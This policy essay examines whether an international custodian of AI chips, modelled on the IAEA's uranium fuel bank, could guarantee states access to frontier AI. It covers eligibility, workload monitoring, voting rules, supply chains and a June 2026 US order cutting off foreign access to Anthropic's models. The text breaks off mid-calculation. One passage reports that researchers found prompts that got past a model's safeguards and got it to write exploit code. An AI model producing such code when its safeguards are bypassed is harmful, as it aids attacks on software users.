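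According to EuroHPC JU, the review for Playground access covers eligibility and technical fit. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes an allocation that would keep about 23 GPUs busy for three months. If they were H100s, they could perform nearly 2 × 10²³ operations in that time. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, a training run of that size would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, whereas a European start-up can expect an answer from EuroHPC JU within a week. EuroHPC JU can decide this quickly because it mainly wants the machines to be used.

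EuroHPC JU's newest rules are stricter about ownership. Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended its founding law so that the Union could invest in AI gigafactories, sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the Union will own a share of the computing time and pass it on to start-ups, and suppliers it considers high-risk may not equip the sites. The Council of the EU also tightened the conditions for organisations from non-participating states to join the consortia that build the sites. Like the LEU Bank's criteria, these safeguards cover who takes part and barely address particular computing jobs.

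The American counterpart is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation opened as a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. US-based researchers and teachers submit proposals, and the pilot matches them with computing time and other resources that its partners contribute. Because the scheme is national, it does not have to choose between governments.

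CERN has to deal with many governments, but its founding convention lets it avoid the hardest decisions. The convention keeps the laboratory out of military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so scientific committees can judge proposed experiments on their merits. Belfield thinks frontier AI would not fit this arrangement because it has obvious military value and attracts spies. A custodian could set up similar committees, but adopting the publication rule would mean turning away every user who wanted to keep their work secret.

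The newest proposal comes from Nigeria. It was made at a meeting in Abuja on 21 and 22 October 2026, led by the country's communications ministry, according to Build Conference's *Building Africa’s Shared Compute and AI Infrastructure*. Camara's *Infrastructures IA* reports that the director of Nigeria's National Centre for AI and Robotics, speaking for the minister, proposed linking Nigerian GPUs with those of Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya. Together the four countries could build language models that none could run alone. *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the pool as one for researchers across the continent. The partners would have to decide early whose language comes first, because a joint training run needs most of the chips at once, and three countries might have to wait while the fourth used their chips.

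### A health ministry asks for time

Suppose an international custodian runs the reserve of 10,000 H100s, and the health ministry of a small member state loses its cloud provider after a foreign government orders the company to stop serving it. The ministry asks for 256 chips for 30 days, about 184,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $430,000 at the March 2026 rental price. It wants the chips for two projects. One would adapt an open-weight model to help nurses in rural clinics decide which patients to send to hospital. The other would predict which mutations might let influenza escape the current vaccine, so that the country can order a better one.

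**Eligibility.** Much like the LEU Bank, the custodian can check that the state has kept its agreements, that a political decision caused the cut-off, and that no other supplier will step in. But the LEU Bank deals with a government that wants to fuel a known reactor, whereas the ministry has hired a foreign contractor whose engineers will log in from abroad. The custodian must find out who the engineers are and who owns the company. Commercial banks do this for new customers, and Ansari thinks cloud companies could soon do it for large computing jobs. However, a customer refused by one provider can go to another.

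**Priority.** None of the bank's criteria ranks one eligible buyer above another, and as far as anyone knows it has never had two at once. A compute pool could face a queue on its first day, because many countries can lose access together. The American order of June 2026 cut off every foreign user of Mythos 5 at once, whereas a diplomatic quarrel might deprive only one country of reactor fuel. Thirty-nine requests as large as the ministry's would fill the reserve. Serving requests in order of arrival would favour members that had prepared theirs in advance. Dividing the time by contribution would favour rich members, and dividing it by need would mean comparing, for example, one country's clinics with another's tax office. The custodian would have to choose a rule before an emergency, because afterwards every member would know which rule favoured it.

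The fuel bank's closest rule on purpose is the clause limiting its uranium to power-reactor fuel. Every buyer signs that clause, so officials don't have to interpret it afresh for each sale. Reviewing the ministry's request takes more work. Suppose the nurses' model has 70 billion weights and the ministry will train it on 20 billion tokens of medical notes. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training would take 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 1 per cent of what the ministry has asked for. A reviewer should ask what the rest is for. The ministry replies that it will train many trial versions and that the influenza project needs most of the computing time.

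That is plausible, but the influenza model is more worrying. A model that predicts which mutations escape a vaccine could help a health service prepare, but it could also help someone choose a virus that the vaccine would not stop. The ministry's honesty and good purpose would be enough for a fuel bank, but here the reviewer still needs a biologist's opinion on how dangerous the finished model would be if others obtained it. Horowitz and Kahn's preference for sector regulators makes sense for the nurses' model, since a medical regulator can judge patient safety better than a compute supplier can. It is less useful for the influenza model, whose main danger lies outside medicine.

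**Checks during the run.** The fuel bank has a similar rule, under which IAEA inspectors track its uranium after delivery by counting it. The custodian can count chips and hours, but those counts would not reveal a switch to a different training run. The ministry's allocation would also be enough to train a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights from scratch on about 16 trillion tokens, and the contractor could do that using exactly the number of chips and hours the ministry had declared.

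**Ownership of the result.** A buyer of LEU needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. A custodian could set similar terms for the models its users make. It might let the ministry keep the nurses' model but forbid it to publish the influenza model. The nurses' model would be a file of about 140 gigabytes, and once it left the building, nobody could track the copies. Keeping the influenza model inside the pool would be safer, but the ministry would need the custodian's permission to use it every flu season, and might reasonably object that its own scientists had done the work.

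**Refusal and appeal.** A state refused by the LEU Bank could complain to the IAEA's Board, but the bank's criteria offer no separate appeal. Sastry and colleagues recommend that national regulators be subject to safeguards such as judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports. If an international custodian refused a user, no court could review the decision unless the custodian's treaty created one.

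The appeal would also have to be quick. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, so its owner has time to argue, but a clinic that has lost its software needs an answer that week. The custodian may also be unable to explain a refusal fully, because explaining why a biology project is dangerous could itself be dangerous, or could reveal another member's intelligence. One workable arrangement would be a small panel of scientists, cleared to see the reasons, with a few days to decide. If the panel missed its deadline, only low-risk work could go ahead automatically. Members would still have to agree on who classifies requests as high or low risk, but they could settle that in advance.

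### What a custodian can learn without reading the work

The ministry would not want foreign officials reading its patients' records, but some checks on how it uses the chips don't require that. Power use, traffic between chips and how much of the time each part of a chip is busy all give clues to what the computers are doing. Training a large model produces a long, steady pattern across many chips, whereas the workload from serving users tends to rise and fall with demand.

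Ansari reports that software using such traces identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. At that accuracy, most alarms could still be false if few jobs were secretly training. Suppose the pool runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of them are secretly training, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so about 7 in 10 alarms would be false. The custodian would need a second check, most likely a conversation with the user. The tests Ansari reports also involved people who weren't trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically measured the software's accuracy when users disguise their work.

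| Method | What it shows | Main weakness | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing records | Which account used which chips, for how long | Stop at the edge of one provider | Usable now |
| Classifying jobs by their traces | Whether a job looks like AI training | Disguised jobs remain largely untested | Usable now if users cooperate |
| Power meters | That a large cluster is working hard | Climate simulations can look similar | Usable now for rough detection |
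| Inspections on site | How many chips there are, and signs of tampering | Slow and labour-intensive | Usable now |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is behind an account | Customers can spread work across providers | Near-term |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations a job performed | Existing counters were made for debugging | Needs research |
| Secure areas inside chips | That an agreed program ran, without revealing its data | Not yet reliable enough for large training runs | Needs research |
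| Replayable training records | That the declared training produced this model | No protocol yet that is both secure and efficient | Needs research |
| Joint approval before a run starts | That every required government agreed | No prototype | Speculative |

A custodian that runs its own data centre would hold the usage records itself and could stop a job by closing an account. It would also be harder to fool by splitting a large run into small ones. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, an open language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have been hidden as 58 jobs of 10²² each. A single custodian would see all 58 unless the user sent some elsewhere, while separate cloud companies would each see only a few.

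A custodian could learn more from records that let an inspector repeat parts of the training. The user saves the model's weights at intervals during training and lists the data used after each save. An inspector later picks one interval, repeats the training from the saved weights and checks that it leads to the next saved version. Someone who had trained a different model would have trouble faking every interval. The inspector needs the training data to do this, so one proposal that Ansari describes is to run the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. A custodian might be useful for that even if it never supplied computing time to users.

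All these methods identify the amount or kind of computation, or confirm that it matches a declaration, but they don't reveal intent. The influenza model would leave the same traces whether a health ministry or a weapons programme was training it, and a replayed record would confirm only that somebody had trained it as described. The distinction between training and use is also weakening. Ansari notes that a model can become more capable after training if it uses more computation on each answer.

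A custodian could control use more closely if it served a finished model instead of renting out chips, because it could filter each request, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. The filter would scan everything users sent. A health ministry might accept automated screening under strict rules, but a defence ministry almost certainly would not.

### When the users are rivals

EuroHPC JU asks for a final report and CERN publishes its results. Rival governments would worry about disclosure as soon as they had to apply, since an application would reveal what a state is working on, how much computing it needs and when. For example, a navy that asked for a thousand chips to analyse underwater sound would give every reviewer valuable information. Sastry and colleagues judge that monitoring workloads is "likely unacceptably intrusive in the international context with current techniques". Even a visit to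 count chips might reveal other secrets.

Banning military work and admitting only users who can be open about what they run is the simplest solution, but it would be less effective than it looks because computing work is easy to move between chips. A state could move the computing for its hospitals and tax offices onto the pool, then give its own chips that this freed to its weapons laboratory.

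A second option is for each government to vouch for its own users, so that the custodian sees only a certificate and the size of each job. Allies might accept this, but rivals would have to trust each other's certificates, at least until chips could prove what they had run. The proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would instead monitor all contact between its AI systems and the outside world. It would also share knowledge of the technologies those systems produced among its members, leaving them few secrets to protect in their AI work.

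Belfield rules out sharing a project with China but thinks an allied project could tell its adversaries when a large training run would start and how much compute it would use, and could share the findings of its risk assessments with sensitive parts removed. That seems more realistic than sharing machines. It could reassure a rival that no surprise was coming but would give the rival no computing time.

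### Who can say no

Members could not vote on every request, because ten thousand chips could handle nearly 500 jobs a year as large as the ministry's, or many thousands of smaller ones. It would be sensible to divide the work as the LEU Bank does, with members agreeing on criteria and an official applying them. The voting rule would still matter for writing those criteria, appointing the official and hearing disputes. Belfield compares three formal rules with an arrangement that leaves the United States in charge, and the compute organisation's plan adds an emergency shutdown.

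| Rule | Who can block | Who can be outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any single member | Nobody |
| One state, one vote, by majority | Any group with at least half the votes | Any smaller group, whatever it has paid |
| Votes weighted by contribution | The largest contributors | Small contributors, even when most of them agree |
| US primacy with consultation | The United States | Every other member |
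| Shutdown by about 30 per cent of members | That 30 per cent | Up to 70 per cent who want the work to continue |

Belfield gives the UN Security Council as his model of consensus, although only its five permanent members can block a decision alone. Under full consensus, any government that disliked the health ministry's state could block its request. But the effect of consensus depends on what the members must agree to. The World Trade Organization reverses the rule when it adopts rulings on trade disputes, so a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, objects. A custodian could likewise release computing time to an eligible state unless all members agreed to refuse. A member applying for time could then block any refusal of its own request, which would strengthen the supply guarantee but alarm anyone worried about the influenza model.

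Each member state has one vote in the IAEA's General Conference. Applied to chip custody, this rule would protect small states as a group, but it would not protect a small state that was unpopular. A majority of states that owned no chips could also outvote the countries that owned most of them, which would probably lead those countries to contribute less.

Weighted voting has the opposite fault, since it can give one member too much power. The International Monetary Fund gives every member some basic votes, plus more according to its financial share. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, so it alone can block the largest decisions, which need 85 per cent. AI compute is far more concentrated than IMF funding. If votes matched the share of the world's AI compute located in each country, the United States would have about 75 per cent, based on figures from Abecassis and colleagues,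 and could outvote all other members combined. EuroHPC JU's practice suggests a compromise in which contributions determine how much machine time each member gets, while a separate rule determines what anyone may use it for.

Belfield expects none of these. He thinks they all risk deadlock or an American defeat, and that Washington would insist on making the decisions after consulting its partners. They could complain or leave, options he calls "voice" and "exit", terms borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit puts real pressure on Washington if the partner supplies something the project needs, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines. The health ministry's government has no such leverage, and if it left, it would only lose the computing time it had asked for.

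The compute organisation's plan would give its members a remote off-switch and let a large minority use it, so that no majority could protect a dangerous project. The 30 per cent threshold is illustrative, and the plan allows for a figure above half. In 2010, for example, the Non-Aligned Movement held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board, too few to block a majority. Under a 30 per cent rule, 11 seats would have been enough to order a shutdown.

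A switch like that makes sense for a training run that might produce something uncontrollable, because the members can restart a run they stopped by mistake. If it covered the whole pool, it would let 11 governments in a body of 35 switch off a hospital service to pressure its owner. The custodian could limit the switch to new training above a set size and leave existing services running, though it would need a reliable way to tell the two apart. The hardware for remote disablement also still needs research, according to Ansari, who considers the idea politically speculative because few states would accept a switch that foreigners could use.

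## Would states believe a guarantee of access?

A custodian would get its chips, software and models from a few companies, whose home governments could order them to stop supplying it. The custodian could not release what it could no longer get, however fairly its members voted. A state deciding whether to rely on the custodian would want to know what the custodian would still have after such an order. The IAEA faced the same question about uranium and spent years on legal agreements before the first cylinder of uranium arrived.

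### Why the LEU Bank's promise is credible

The IAEA doesn't have to ask a supplier for uranium in a crisis, because it already owns the uranium in the store. Kazakhstan could seize the cylinders or refuse to let them out, but the host agreement, published in French as the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), forbids both. The agreement places the uranium under the agency's control and in its legal possession, and bars Kazakh authorities from searching, requisitioning, confiscating or expropriating it, whether by government order, court ruling or new law. People may enter the store without the Director General's consent only to carry out official inspections, provide contracted services or deal with an emergency, and the operator must log every visit.

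Kazakhstan also exempts the agency's property from its export bans, provided the agency lists at least 90 days ahead what it will move. If the power or the internet connection fails, the authorities must treat the bank's needs as equal to those of essential government bodies. Kazakhstan charges one euro a year for storage and pays for the electricity, heating and local staff. The agreement runs for ten years from January 2017 and renews automatically unless one side gives a year's notice. If Kazakhstan broke the agreement and the agency had to leave the country, Kazakhstan would pay for the move.

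Kazakhstan has no ocean coast, so most buyers' uranium would have to cross a neighbour. Russia signed a transit agreement in June 2015, and China signed one in April 2017. The IAEA says Russia's agreement covers uranium going both to and from the bank. Orano's shipment came through Russia, and Marta Ferrari, who was running the project for the IAEA, said afterwards that the agency was confident it could use the route for a customer (AKIpress, *IAEA LEU Bank becomes operational with delivery of low enriched uranium*, 2019). With two routes, one refusal would not strand the uranium, though a buyer on bad terms with both Moscow and Beijing might still worry. No buyer is known to have tested these promises.

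An AI custodian could copy much of this arrangement. It could buy its machines outright, put them in a willing country and sign nearly the same host agreement. It wouldn't need rail transport, because it would deliver answers over a network. But the host agreement binds only Kazakhstan, which is enough for the uranium because Kazakhstan has physical control of it. The United States would probably have the most control over an AI custodian, wherever the machines were. A data centre also needs spare parts, software fixes and new models, while the uranium needs nothing more from its sellers.

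### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

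The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order withheld from foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese supplier.

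The government lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). This approval covered only a set of US organisations, so American cyber-defenders got the model back before foreign ones. The same day OpenAI, which was under similar pressure, announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to partners the US government had approved. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not mention those partners.

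Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and computing power for the government's own tests. According to Noqta, a small Tunisian outlet, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or the company broke its commitments. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

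The next ban could last longer. This one affected American customers as much as foreign ones, which gave people in the United States a reason to press for its end. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for the law firm's clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Once such controls exist, a government can cut off foreigners without affecting its own citizens.

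### How it looked from abroad

The European Commission's public response was mild. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2026) that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Decoder reported that he also called the security of such models a shared challenge and said the order further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. *Dependence Day?* (2026), from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, was blunter, describing the order as a significant step towards making it normal to cut off access to foreign services.

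Politicians who agree on little else drew the same lesson. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) names the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right Jordan Bardella in France, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, among those who called for AI sovereignty. Many of these people wanted European AI before June, so their statements are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. But the statements show that a government relying on an American guarantee would now have to defend it against opponents who can cite a vivid example.

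Some analysts read the order more charitably, according to 150sec. They argue that the administration wanted the model off for everyone and used export control because it was the most convenient legal tool. On this reading, allies lost access without being specifically targeted. That may well be true, but it would do little to reassure a state considering a guarantee, because it means that good relations with Washington would not have protected that state.

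*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, focuses on secrecy. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the US government a first look at models above a classified threshold. The European Union can also demand access to models, but under a published law. A state can tell from the LEU Bank's criteria whether it qualifies, but it cannot estimate its chance of losing access to a model when both the threshold and the evidence are secret. Anthropic made much the same complaint, and said it would accept the government having the power to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process.

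### The workshop on "assured access"

Five days after the order, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Stanford University brought together experts from industry, universities and civil society to discuss what other countries want from AI. Their conclusions appear in *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. It considers an offer of "assured access", in which the United States would guarantee a country access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security.

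The participants saw three obstacles. First, other countries often don't regard the United States as a credible long-term partner. Second, without trust, an assurance matters less than what each side could do to the other, and many states may have little bargaining power. A deal looks most feasible with a country that has something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and the memo doesn't identify what other states would offer. Third, even a country with such an asset may be able to threaten to withhold it only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere.

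The two sides also fear different things. American officials would ask for commitments against catastrophic risks, while many other governments worry more about jobs, dependence and development. For example, after the June order, people abroad mostly discussed the American "kill switch" rather than what the models could do.

The memo reports the views of experts at an American event, not those of the governments concerned, so it indicates the likely objections but not which governments hold them. A custodian would be more trustworthy than a purely American promise, but only for things it already held. It might help more with bargaining power. If India and Brazil belonged to the same custodian as a small state with nothing to trade, they could all agree to treat a cut-off of one member as a cut-off of all. The memo leaves open whether countries can pool their leverage this way, and India would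 have to risk its own access for a country it might not care about. The disagreement over risk would remain, because poorer members could see a custodian that attached safety conditions to its help as one more supplier with demands.

### Where the supply could be cut

Belfield compares the nuclear and AI supply chains. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls items that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3. Belfield counts this in favour of regulation because a few companies are easier to watch, but the same fact counts against a supply guarantee.

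Suppose, for illustration, that chipmaking has five stages with one company at each, and that each company's government has a 1 in 20 chance of blocking sales to the custodian in a given year. If the governments decide independently, the chance that at least one blocks sales is 23 per cent. With two companies at every stage, each under a different government, both governments would have to block sales at the same stage to cut off supply, and the chance of that falls to about 1 per cent. Real governments don't decide independently, since allies coordinate their export controls. A second source would therefore help most if it came from outside the alliance, which in practice means China. RUSI notes that Chinese companies are catching up in making their own chips. A custodian that ran both Chinese and allied chips could still buy chips if either side refused to sell, but it would have to maintain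 two sets of software.

New chips are only one of the things a running reserve needs:

| What the reserve needs | Who could cut it off | When users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | The government of any sole supplier | When the custodian next tried to expand |
| Repairs and spare parts | Manufacturers and their governments | Gradually, over years |
| Software updates | The chipmaker | Gradually, as security holes accumulated |
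| Model updates | The model's developer | Within months |
| Electricity | The host, or an attacker | Within days, once generator fuel ran out |
| Network links | The host and countries the cables cross | At once |
| Freedom from seizure | The host's courts and police | When officials arrived |
| Permission under export law | Chiefly the United States | The same day, if an American company ran the service |

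A reserve would lose few of its chips to failure each year, which makes repairs less urgent. If the custodian owned the reserve of 10,000 H100s described earlier, it would lose between 80 and 165 in the first year at the Delta cluster's failure rates. After five years without replacements, it would still have at least 9,200. Servers usually hold eight of these chips, so technicians would have to take parts from broken servers to keep others complete. They would also need pumps, power supplies and network switches. Buying 5 per cent extra chips at the start would cover three to six years of failures.

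Installed software also keeps working after the updates stop, but attackers could exploit flaws that no longer get fixed, and models such as Mythos 5 are very good at finding such flaws. Isolating the machines would reduce this risk. The custodian should also check whether its encrypted processing has to consult the manufacturer before it unlocks a model. If it does, the manufacturer could keep the model locked, and the model might not run again after a power cut.

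Network links are easier to protect. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 H100s running a very large model would send out about 17 megabits of text per second, which a satellite connection could carry. Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA already promises unobstructed satellite links for the fuel bank, which has little need for them. Electricity is harder to guarantee because the chips and their cooling would draw about 14 megawatts. The host could promise them the same priority as its essential government bodies, as Kazakhstan does for the fuel bank, but in a severe shortage it would have to choose between powering foreigners' computers and its own hospitals. An enemy might also attack the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

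Export law is the most serious weakness because no host can exempt a custodian from American export bans, whereas Kazakhstan could exempt the fuel bank's uranium from its own. The US order of 12 June covered foreign nationals wherever they were. According to it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, it rested on a classification that the US government introduced in January 2025. A similar order could forbid American companies to repair the custodian's machines or update its models, and could put its American employees at legal risk if they kept working.

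### What the remedies would buy

No remedy covers all of these weaknesses, and they would last for very different times. The durations here are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Protects against | How long it would last without the supplier's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Several host countries | One host seizing or unplugging the machines | About five years, with spare parts |
| Legal immunity | The host's courts, police and new laws | Indefinitely against the host; no protection from a foreign supplier |
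| Capacity prepaid with an American company | Shortages and price rises | Hours |
| Capacity prepaid with a company elsewhere | Orders to American cloud companies | Until the company's next chip order is at risk, perhaps months |
| A deposited model on the custodian's own machines | The developer withdrawing its service | Months at the frontier, years for existing services |

If the custodian split its machines equally among three host countries, it would keep two-thirds of its capacity if one host turned hostile. But it would have more copies of each model to guard, and all three sites would depend on the same chipmaker, which could stop supplying all of them at once.

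**Legal immunity.** The IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan protects property that the agency owns, holds or administers. Similar wording probably wouldn't cover capacity rented in a company's data centre, because the company would still hold the machines, so the custodian would be better protected if it ran its own. Enforcing such an agreement is also slow. In a dispute between Kazakhstan and the agency, one side could take six months to name its arbitrator, and the arbitrators could then go another six months without agreeing on a chairman. A reactor owner with fuel in the core might be able to wait that long, but the ban of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so a similar ban could end before both sides had named their arbitrators.

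**Prepaid capacity.** Payment in advance gives the custodian a claim for damages if the company fails to deliver, but the company must still obey its own country's law. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services there. That pledge has some value, but Anthropic obeyed its order the same evening, and a lawsuit would probably have outlasted the ban. A company outside the United States could resist for longer, but it would still need chips for its other customers, and American officials could easily threaten that supply.

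**A deposited model** is the most promising remedy, provided that the developer has handed over the weights before any quarrel and the custodian can unlock them without the supplier's government. But it would soon fall behind. Leicht's *Cut Off*, written before the June order, puts "fast followers" such as DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier, though RUSI considers the evidence for such figures disputed. If a cut-off came four months after the deposit, the deposited model would stay better than anything the custodian's users could download for perhaps another two to five months. Existing services could still run on it for years.

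The model's safeguards would deteriorate sooner. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff in the month before it launched Fable 5, and still needed a new filter within three weeks. It expects someone to eventually find a technique that defeats the safeguards broadly. A custodian that could not keep up would have to restrict the model to vetted users, which would exclude many of the people the guarantee was meant for.

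None of these remedies would get a member the next frontier model, because the custodian would still need the developer's government to keep its word. Leicht suggests that a country offer American data centres cheap or guaranteed electricity in return for a contractual right to frontier AI. Companies that broke the contract would be left with data centres they couldn't power, so they would lobby against Washington if it forced them to break it.

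The June order suggests that this threat would be better at shortening a ban than at deterring one. A site with 10,000 H100s would cost about $320 million at the Memphis price, a small sum for Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at more than $900 billion. Anthropic shut off its best models to every customer in the world because the government told it to. Lobbying may have helped to bring them back, but it did not prevent the order. A country would have to host a very large share of a company's computing before the threat mattered much, and few countries have that much spare electricity.

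Washington could also make a promise like Britain's enrichment bond. In a model agreement published by the IAEA, the supplier state promises uninterrupted enrichment services "without any additional demands" beyond international obligations and its published export rules. The AI equivalent would commit Washington to publish in advance the grounds for a cut-off and to ask for nothing more from a customer that met the conditions. In June 2026 it did neither, since its letter left out the details and Anthropic made new commitments before the controls were lifted. The Stanford memo leaves to further research how such a policy could stay credible from one administration to the next, particularly for countries with little bargaining power.

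## Would guaranteed access persuade states not to build their own frontier AI?

A government could fully trust a guarantee of access and still build its own frontier AI, just as a state with a secure fuel supply can still build an enrichment plant. The guarantee's possible effect depends on what that government would do without it.

Guaranteed access could persuade only a small group of countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and the larger members of the European Union. They could try to build frontier AI alone or, more plausibly, together. The United States and China already have frontier developers and would be the custodian's suppliers, so a promise of access to their own technology would give them no reason to stop. Most other countries lack the money, chips and engineers for a frontier project. A guarantee might bring them better software for hospitals and tax offices,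 but they would not build frontier AI even without it.

Even if guaranteed access persuaded a government, it would not necessarily persuade that country's companies. If France decided it no longer needed a national champion, the French developer Mistral could keep developing AI as long as it found customers and investors.

### What the middle group is building

Japan's main project is Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industrial machines. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, a multimodal model around fiscal year 2028, and a robotics model around 2030. South Korea pays several groups of companies to compete at building national models. Its science ministry counted eight Korean models among the world's notable ones in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese models.

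The European Union is funding data centres. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. They would receive up to €10 billion of public money, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from investors. The first should open around mid-2028. In April the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha.

Governments explain these projects mostly in terms of control. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told Bloomberg (2026) that Canada and European countries had to work together to get "the ingredients to compete and have control". Brookings similarly warns that a country that runs its defence, health service and factories on foreign AI stays formally sovereign, but decisions made in Washington or Beijing could limit what it can do in practice. Industrial policy is also a motive. Japan's manufacturers hold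 decades of factory data and want to profit from it themselves.

Little of this is frontier AI. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on power grids, railways, hospitals and similar systems instead of trying to match the leaders. Buyers of these systems care which country's law the operator answers to. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, tells middle powers to invest in research and skills because the United States and China already crowd the frontier. Guaranteed access to the best American model would not help a railway company that wants its control software governed by Japanese law. Most of the middle group's current projects would probably go ahead with or without a custodian.

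One of Brookings' suggestions resembles a fuel bank. The coalition could jointly buy and maintain an inventory of advanced AI chips, with open-weight models as a fallback if access to private ones ends. The chips would become outdated as quickly as any others, but the proposal shows that states can insure their supply while building their own AI, and a government may want to do both.

### The price of a frontier project

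The guarantee might prevent a larger project that no government has yet approved. After the American order of June 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that it would cost allied countries roughly $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier themselves.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
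| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| About 3,000 staff, including buying out their shares in American AI companies | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and existing supercomputers, to start work sooner | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | $3 billion |

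The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht calls the total a rough approximation and warns that the chip figures could be well off. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, mostly on AI infrastructure. Noetra's cluster would have less than 1 per cent as many chips as Leicht's project, although its chips are a newer type.

Leicht considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely founders of the project. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and Washington could offer each of them a separate deal. The project would also need American chips. Its members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington stopped the sales, and that threat would use up their best bargaining power. If all went well, a frontier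 model might follow within two years of launch, but Leicht does not expect any of this to happen.

Leicht also rejects the compromise of a cheaper national developer that stays a few months behind. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models and those models determine which countries prosper, a slightly weaker model would help little. If it doesn't withhold them, importing them costs less. One blogger, guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, admired the essay but worried that it had accidentally made a case for doing nothing. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht is more open to developers behind the frontier. He suggests that European allies might keep one such as Mistral as a shared fallback in case they are cut off, provided nobody treats it as a route to the frontier.

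That essay also distinguishes three things an importer might fear: repeated price rises, rationing when computing power runs short, and a complete loss of access. Competition between suppliers limits price rises fairly well, and a mixture of suppliers and home data centres reduces the risk from rationing. A frontier project makes sense mainly as insurance against losing access completely, so the decision to build one depends heavily on how likely that seems.

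### A worked choice

Suppose a government must decide now whether to build its own frontier AI, because the project would take years and starting after a cut-off would be too late. Access to foreign frontier AI is worth 100 units to it over the period, while a home-built substitute is worth 70 and costs 40 to build. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the decision depends on. If the 40 units stand for Leicht's $500 billion, access is worth $1.25 trillion.

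Let *p* be the probability that foreign access continues throughout. A government that builds its own model can still use the foreign one while it is available. If access ends, only a government that has built its own model has something to fall back on.

Build: 100*p* + 70(1 − *p*) − 40

Don't build: 100*p* + 0(1 − *p*)

The 100*p* appears on both sides and cancels out. Forgoing the project is better when

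0 > 70(1 − *p*) − 40

which means 1 − *p* < 40/70, or *p* > 3/7. Continued access has to be more than about 43 per cent likely.

A cut-off may be much worse than having no AI. A country that has reorganised its hospitals, banks and defences around a foreign model could lose more than it had gained. If a cut-off costs the non-builder 100, the comparison becomes

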